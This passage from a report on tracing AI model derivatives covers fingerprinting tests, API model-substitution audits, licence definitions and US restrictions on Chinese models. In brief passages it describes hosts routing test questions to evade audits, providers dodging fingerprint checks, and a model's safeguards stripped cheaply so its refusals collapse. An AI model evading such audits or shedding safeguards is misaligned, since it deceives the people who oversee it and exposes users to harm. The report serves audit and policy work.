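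These results are strong, but they establish only that two models are related. Two models fine-tuned from the same ancestor also count as related, so a positive result does not show that one derives from the other. It also does not show how differently the two behave. The biggest practical limit is access, since a company that sells a closed model will rarely hand over its weights.

### Testing descent through a model's answers

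An auditor who doesn't have the weights can look for traces of the parent in the suspect model's answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) distinguishes watermarks from fingerprints. A watermark is a signal that the developer builds into a model, so it helps only if the developer planned ahead. A fingerprint is a distinctive pattern that arises during ordinary training.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a fingerprinting method that needs only the ability to send prompts. It measures how often the suspect model and its supposed parent produce the same next token, and compares this with the rate for unrelated models. If the suspect matched its supposed parent on 70% of prompts and each of ten unrelated models on 40% to 48%, that would be good evidence of descent. A 50% match with the supposed parent would be much weaker evidence, because capable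 models often produce the same token even when they are unrelated.

Zhang and colleagues use multiple-choice questions that the parent gets wrong. Like CAPA, their method relies on shared mistakes revealing more than shared correct answers. They rotate the order of the options and keep a question only if the parent consistently prefers the same wrong answer by a clear margin and few unrelated models choose it. They then count how often the suspect gives the parent's answer.

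Carefully chosen questions distinguish a derived model from an unrelated one much better than random questions do. On 40 random questions, an instruction-following version of a Qwen2.5 model matched its parent 32 times, while an unrelated model matched that parent 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

Zhang and colleagues set the method to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs as related. At that rate, it detected 87.8% of the related pairs among 770 pairs of models, and 93.5% among another 1,260 pairs that covered different ways of running the models.

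A 1% false positive rate can still be too high for mass screening. Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from a banned one. With a detection rate of 87.8%, the test finds about 88 of them, but it also flags 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the flagged models do not descend from the banned one. The test would be good for deciding which companies to ask for records, but it would be poor evidence for a penalty on its own.

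The method also assumes that the suspect model's provider is not trying to evade it, since a provider that recognised the questions could change the model's answers. The auditor also needs the parent model's exact scores for each possible next token. Anyone can get these from an open-weight model, but for a closed model the auditor may need the developer's help.

### Checking which model an API serves

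Companies often reach a model through an API, which lets their software send text to a host and get text back. The host says which model it is running, but the customer sees only the replies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a host could secretly substitute another model, such as a quantised copy that costs less to run. The host could also mix genuine and substitute replies, or recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

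Mild quantisation is especially hard to detect from outside because, as Rane found, even an unmodified model's texts can change when the software restarts.

*API-TAIL* (2026) sets out a test that allows for legitimate variation in how a model is run. The test scores how typical each reply is of the genuine model, then adjusts the scores for the temperature the host appears to be using, since a higher temperature makes every model's replies more unusual. It then counts the replies that still look atypical and compares that count with the counts that legitimate ways of running the model produce.

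The researchers collected 143,955 replies from real services, including 26 honest ones that ran a Qwen or a Gemma model. The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each honest service. When a host substituted another model for 10% of replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

These rates are good enough to justify a complaint to the host, but not to impose automatic penalties. A customer who tested an honest service once a month, with the maximum 6.9% false alarm rate on each test, would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the tests were independent. An alarm also does not prove that the weights have changed, because a host could presumably trigger one by steering the genuine model strongly enough.

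### The six changes under each method

The table assumes that an auditor knows which original model to compare with. The last row adds a quantised copy. The entries on output tests are estimates because strong steering or heavy training could weaken the fingerprint.

| Change | Hash of the weights file | Nearest label on Hugging Face | Comparison of weights | Output test for descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
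| System prompt | Same | None | Identical | Probably positive |
| Document retrieval | Same | None | Identical | Probably positive |
| Steering vector | Same | None | Identical | Probably positive |
| Bias edit | Different | Fine-tune | Almost identical | Probably positive |
| LoRA adapter, separate | Same | Adapter | Identical, apart from the extra file | Probably positive |
| LoRA adapter, merged | Different | Fine-tune | Clearly related | Probably positive |
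| Full fine-tuning | Different | Fine-tune | Clearly related | Probably positive |
| Quantised copy | Different | Quantised | Clearly related | Probably positive |

The tests for descent give nearly the same result in every row. A regulator can use them to identify the model the firm started from, but not to decide whether the firm has changed it enough to take on a developer's duties.

### Why distillation leaves no shared weights

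A student model can learn a lot from its teacher without containing any of the teacher's weights. Suppose the teacher multiplies a number by 1 and then by 2. A student that multiplies by 4 and then by 0.5 gives the same result for every input, even though they share no weights. Distillation likewise matches only the teacher's outputs, so the student's weights need not match the teacher's.

Zhu and colleagues therefore class a student trained from its own random starting weights as independent of its teacher. If the student started from an existing model, their tests would trace it to that model. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama that it had fine-tuned on text written by its R1 model. A comparison of weights would trace these models to Meta, although much of their new reasoning ability came from DeepSeek's text.

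Output tests might detect a resemblance between student and teacher, but the resemblance could have an innocent explanation. People post chatbots' answers on the web, and a developer that trains on web text will collect some of them unintentionally. Two models can also resemble each other because both learned from a third.

Proof of distillation is therefore more likely to come from training records or from the teacher model's account logs. Representative Bill Huizenga's 2026 bill, described in Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026), targets companies in China and Russia that improperly extract answers from American models. An authority can investigate that extraction without proving anything about the student model's weights.

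### What licences call a derivative

Developers of open-weight models can define derivatives in their licences, and some definitions include students.

Meta's licences treat training on a model's outputs separately from derivative works. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using the models' outputs to improve other large language models. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed it, but anyone who distributes the resulting model has to put "Llama" at the start of its name, even if the model contains no Llama weights.

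Google's terms for Gemma 3 and earlier Gemma models go further. They define a derivative as any modification of Gemma, any work based on it, or any other model created by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, parameters, operations or outputs to make the new model perform similarly. The definition expressly includes training on synthetic data from Gemma, but Gemma's outputs are not themselves derivatives.

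OpenRAIL is a family of licences that let people use and share a model but prohibit a list of harmful uses. The usual version for models defines a derivative in nearly the same way as Google does, but also includes models made by transferring patterns from the original model's activations. Anyone who passes on a derivative must also pass on the list of prohibited uses.

Under the Gemma and OpenRAIL definitions, the example firm's bias edit, merged adapter and full fine-tuning are clearly modifications. A separate adapter is probably a work based on the model. A steered copy probably counts too, because "modification" in its ordinary sense covers a lasting change to how a model computes its answers. OpenRAIL's reference to activations does not determine whether steering counts, since it concerns transferring patterns to another model. A system prompt is the least likely of these changes to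 count.

A student model is a derivative under these two definitions only if the developer transferred the patterns to make it perform similarly to the original model. A general chatbot trained on millions of Gemma's answers would qualify. A small model that learned from Gemma only to sort customer complaints into ten categories arguably would not, because it can do almost nothing else that Gemma does.

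Licences can use such broad definitions because they mainly require an honest firm to pass on some terms. The definitions are much harder to enforce against student models, which are trained on another model's outputs, than against fine-tuned copies, because comparing weights cannot reveal the connection. A developer that found Gemma's answers on a public website and trained on them may also never have agreed to Google's terms.

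### American restrictions on Chinese models

A broad definition of a derivative has more serious consequences in a procurement ban, where a company can lose its government contracts over one. The United States already bans some Chinese models from defence work, and Congress is considering wider restrictions.

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* requires the Department of Defense to remove covered AI from its systems and bars contractors from using it to perform defence contracts, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law. Covered AI means "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek, by its parent High Flyer, or by companies that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least a 20% stake in. The department can grant waivers for purposes such as research, testing and mission-critical work. Section 6604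 of the same act bans DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems.

Section 1532 does not mention fine-tuned models or other derivatives. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) warns that "successor" could raise complex questions about the ban's reach. The wording suggests a narrow reading, because DeepSeek or a High Flyer company must also have developed the successor. "Successor" most naturally means DeepSeek's own later models, not an American firm's modified version of an existing one.

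A contractor could still break the ban by using a modified version. If the example firm started from a DeepSeek model and added a system prompt, retrieval, a steering vector or a separate adapter, it would still be running DeepSeek's original weights. If it edited one bias term, the other 70 billion parameters would still be DeepSeek's work. Full fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would give the firm a better argument that it had developed something new, but still a weak one, because nearly all of the model's knowledge would come from DeepSeek's training.

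The ban gives odd results for distillation. It covers DeepSeek's fine-tuned versions of Llama because DeepSeek developed them, although they started from Meta's weights. An American model that learned from DeepSeek's answers but started from random weights would be hard to describe as DeepSeek's work. Tests for descent cannot establish who developed a model, which is what the law depends on. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, treated a Qwen3 model as unrelated to the Qwen2.5 model in their example, although Alibaba made both.

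For other Chinese developers, section 1532 only requires the Secretary of Defense to consider issuing guidance against models that pose a risk to national security. The statute defines these companies separately from those under the automatic ban, although Freshfields describes the ban as covering both. As Freshfields says, contractors will need to investigate where their models came from. The firm expects the government to require certification, and a contractor that certified falsely could face a claim for fraud.

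**Civilian contracts.** The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, first proposed a strict rule for its AI contracts. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the draft prohibited any AI component that a foreign entity had made, developed or controlled, including foreign open-source parts of a model. An American company's fine-tuned version of Qwen would have had little chance of complying.

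The GSA relaxed the rule in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that contractors would instead have to "maximize" their use of language models that American companies develop, manage and operate. They could still use incidental foreign components, such as open-source ones, if these created no security or foreign control risk. A small Chinese model that sorts search results might count as incidental to a larger product, but the base model that writes all of a chatbot's answers could hardly count as incidental.

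The revised draft also avoids some arguments about who has made a new model by including a separate role for a company that selects, configures and adapts a model for a particular use, including through system prompts and retrieval. The example firm would probably have both this role and that of the company that delivers the finished product, whichever of the six changes it made.

The draft defines a "material change" as any modification that "could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract. The Association for Competitive Technology objects that almost any software update could do this, and that contractors cannot collect and report them all. The objection is fair because the definition might cover a corrected spelling in a system prompt as well as changes that should count, such as a steering vector that could weaken refusals.

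Crowell & Moring add that contractors would not have to disclose model weights. The government itself could then not compare a contractor's weights with those of the Chinese base models, even though the base models are public. The contractor could instead sign the hash of the weights it uses and let an independent laboratory compare them and report the result without releasing the file.

Another proposal, the No Adversarial AI Act, would have the government keep a list of models that originate in adversary countries. PYMNTS reports that federal agencies could not buy or use a listed model, with some exceptions. A list of names works well for unmodified models, but it would miss a derivative with a new name unless the law also required suppliers to declare which models they had built on.

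### The House investigation and Cursor

On 20 November 2026, Representatives John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China announced it in the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which lists the models' origins and possible unauthorised distillation among the investigation's subjects.

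In the foreword to the 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, the chairmen warn that companies can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products. They write that tracing these derivatives is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment", such as the Huawei hardware that Congress later paid to remove from American networks.

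The committees' clearest example is Cursor, a popular coding tool. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Cursor's maker, Anysphere, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The committees cite Anysphere's technical report for this, but note that the connection became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Customers who knew only the product's name had no reason to think it was built on a Chinese model.

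The rules also treat Composer 2 differently in the US and Europe. The automatic US defence ban would not apply, because Moonshot is not DeepSeek or, as far as is publicly known, a High Flyer company. If the Secretary of Defense issued guidance against Moonshot's models, a contractor would have to decide whether Moonshot or Anysphere had "developed" Composer 2. In Europe, the answer would depend mainly on whether Anysphere had used more than a third of the base model's training compute.

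Spending records would not reveal most such uses. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers and has paid no Chinese developer. DoorDash told the committees it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. An inventory with that cut-off would miss many small projects. The example firm's adapter, for instance, costs less than $50 to train.

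According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairmen want a standard for recording where models come from, an AI bill of materials, and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work. The first two would help with many kinds of problem, including faults in American models. The ban would need to define a derivative, or suppliers and agencies would disagree about whether it covers products like Composer 2.

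How broad the definition should be depends on the risk. The committees acknowledge that running a Chinese model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, whatever the model's ancestry. Ancestry also does not reliably predict whether a model refuses harmful requests. Bot Mutiny reports that a Chinese model by the company Zhipu refused about 95% of such requests, but between 3% and 6% after someone weakened its safeguards for an estimated $4,400, even though both versions have the same ancestry.

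The best argument for a rule based on descent is that tests may miss some faults. The committees warn that ordinary evaluations may not detect some differences in how Chinese models behave. If a developer had hidden a harmful behaviour in a model's weights, fine-tuning might not remove it, and a buyer could reasonably refuse every model that inherited those weights. This argument supports a ban on models that contain weights from a listed parent. An auditor with access to both models' weight files could check whether a model falls under the ban.

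It gives less support to a ban on every model that learned from Chinese outputs. A model can pick up unwanted traits from another model's text, but nobody could reliably identify every model trained this way, and a strict rule might catch American models that had only trained on web pages containing Chinese chatbots' answers. Such a ban would also make origin harder to define. The chairmen write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. If learning from outputs were enough to make a model a derivative, some of the Chinese models they want to ban would be derivatives of American ones.
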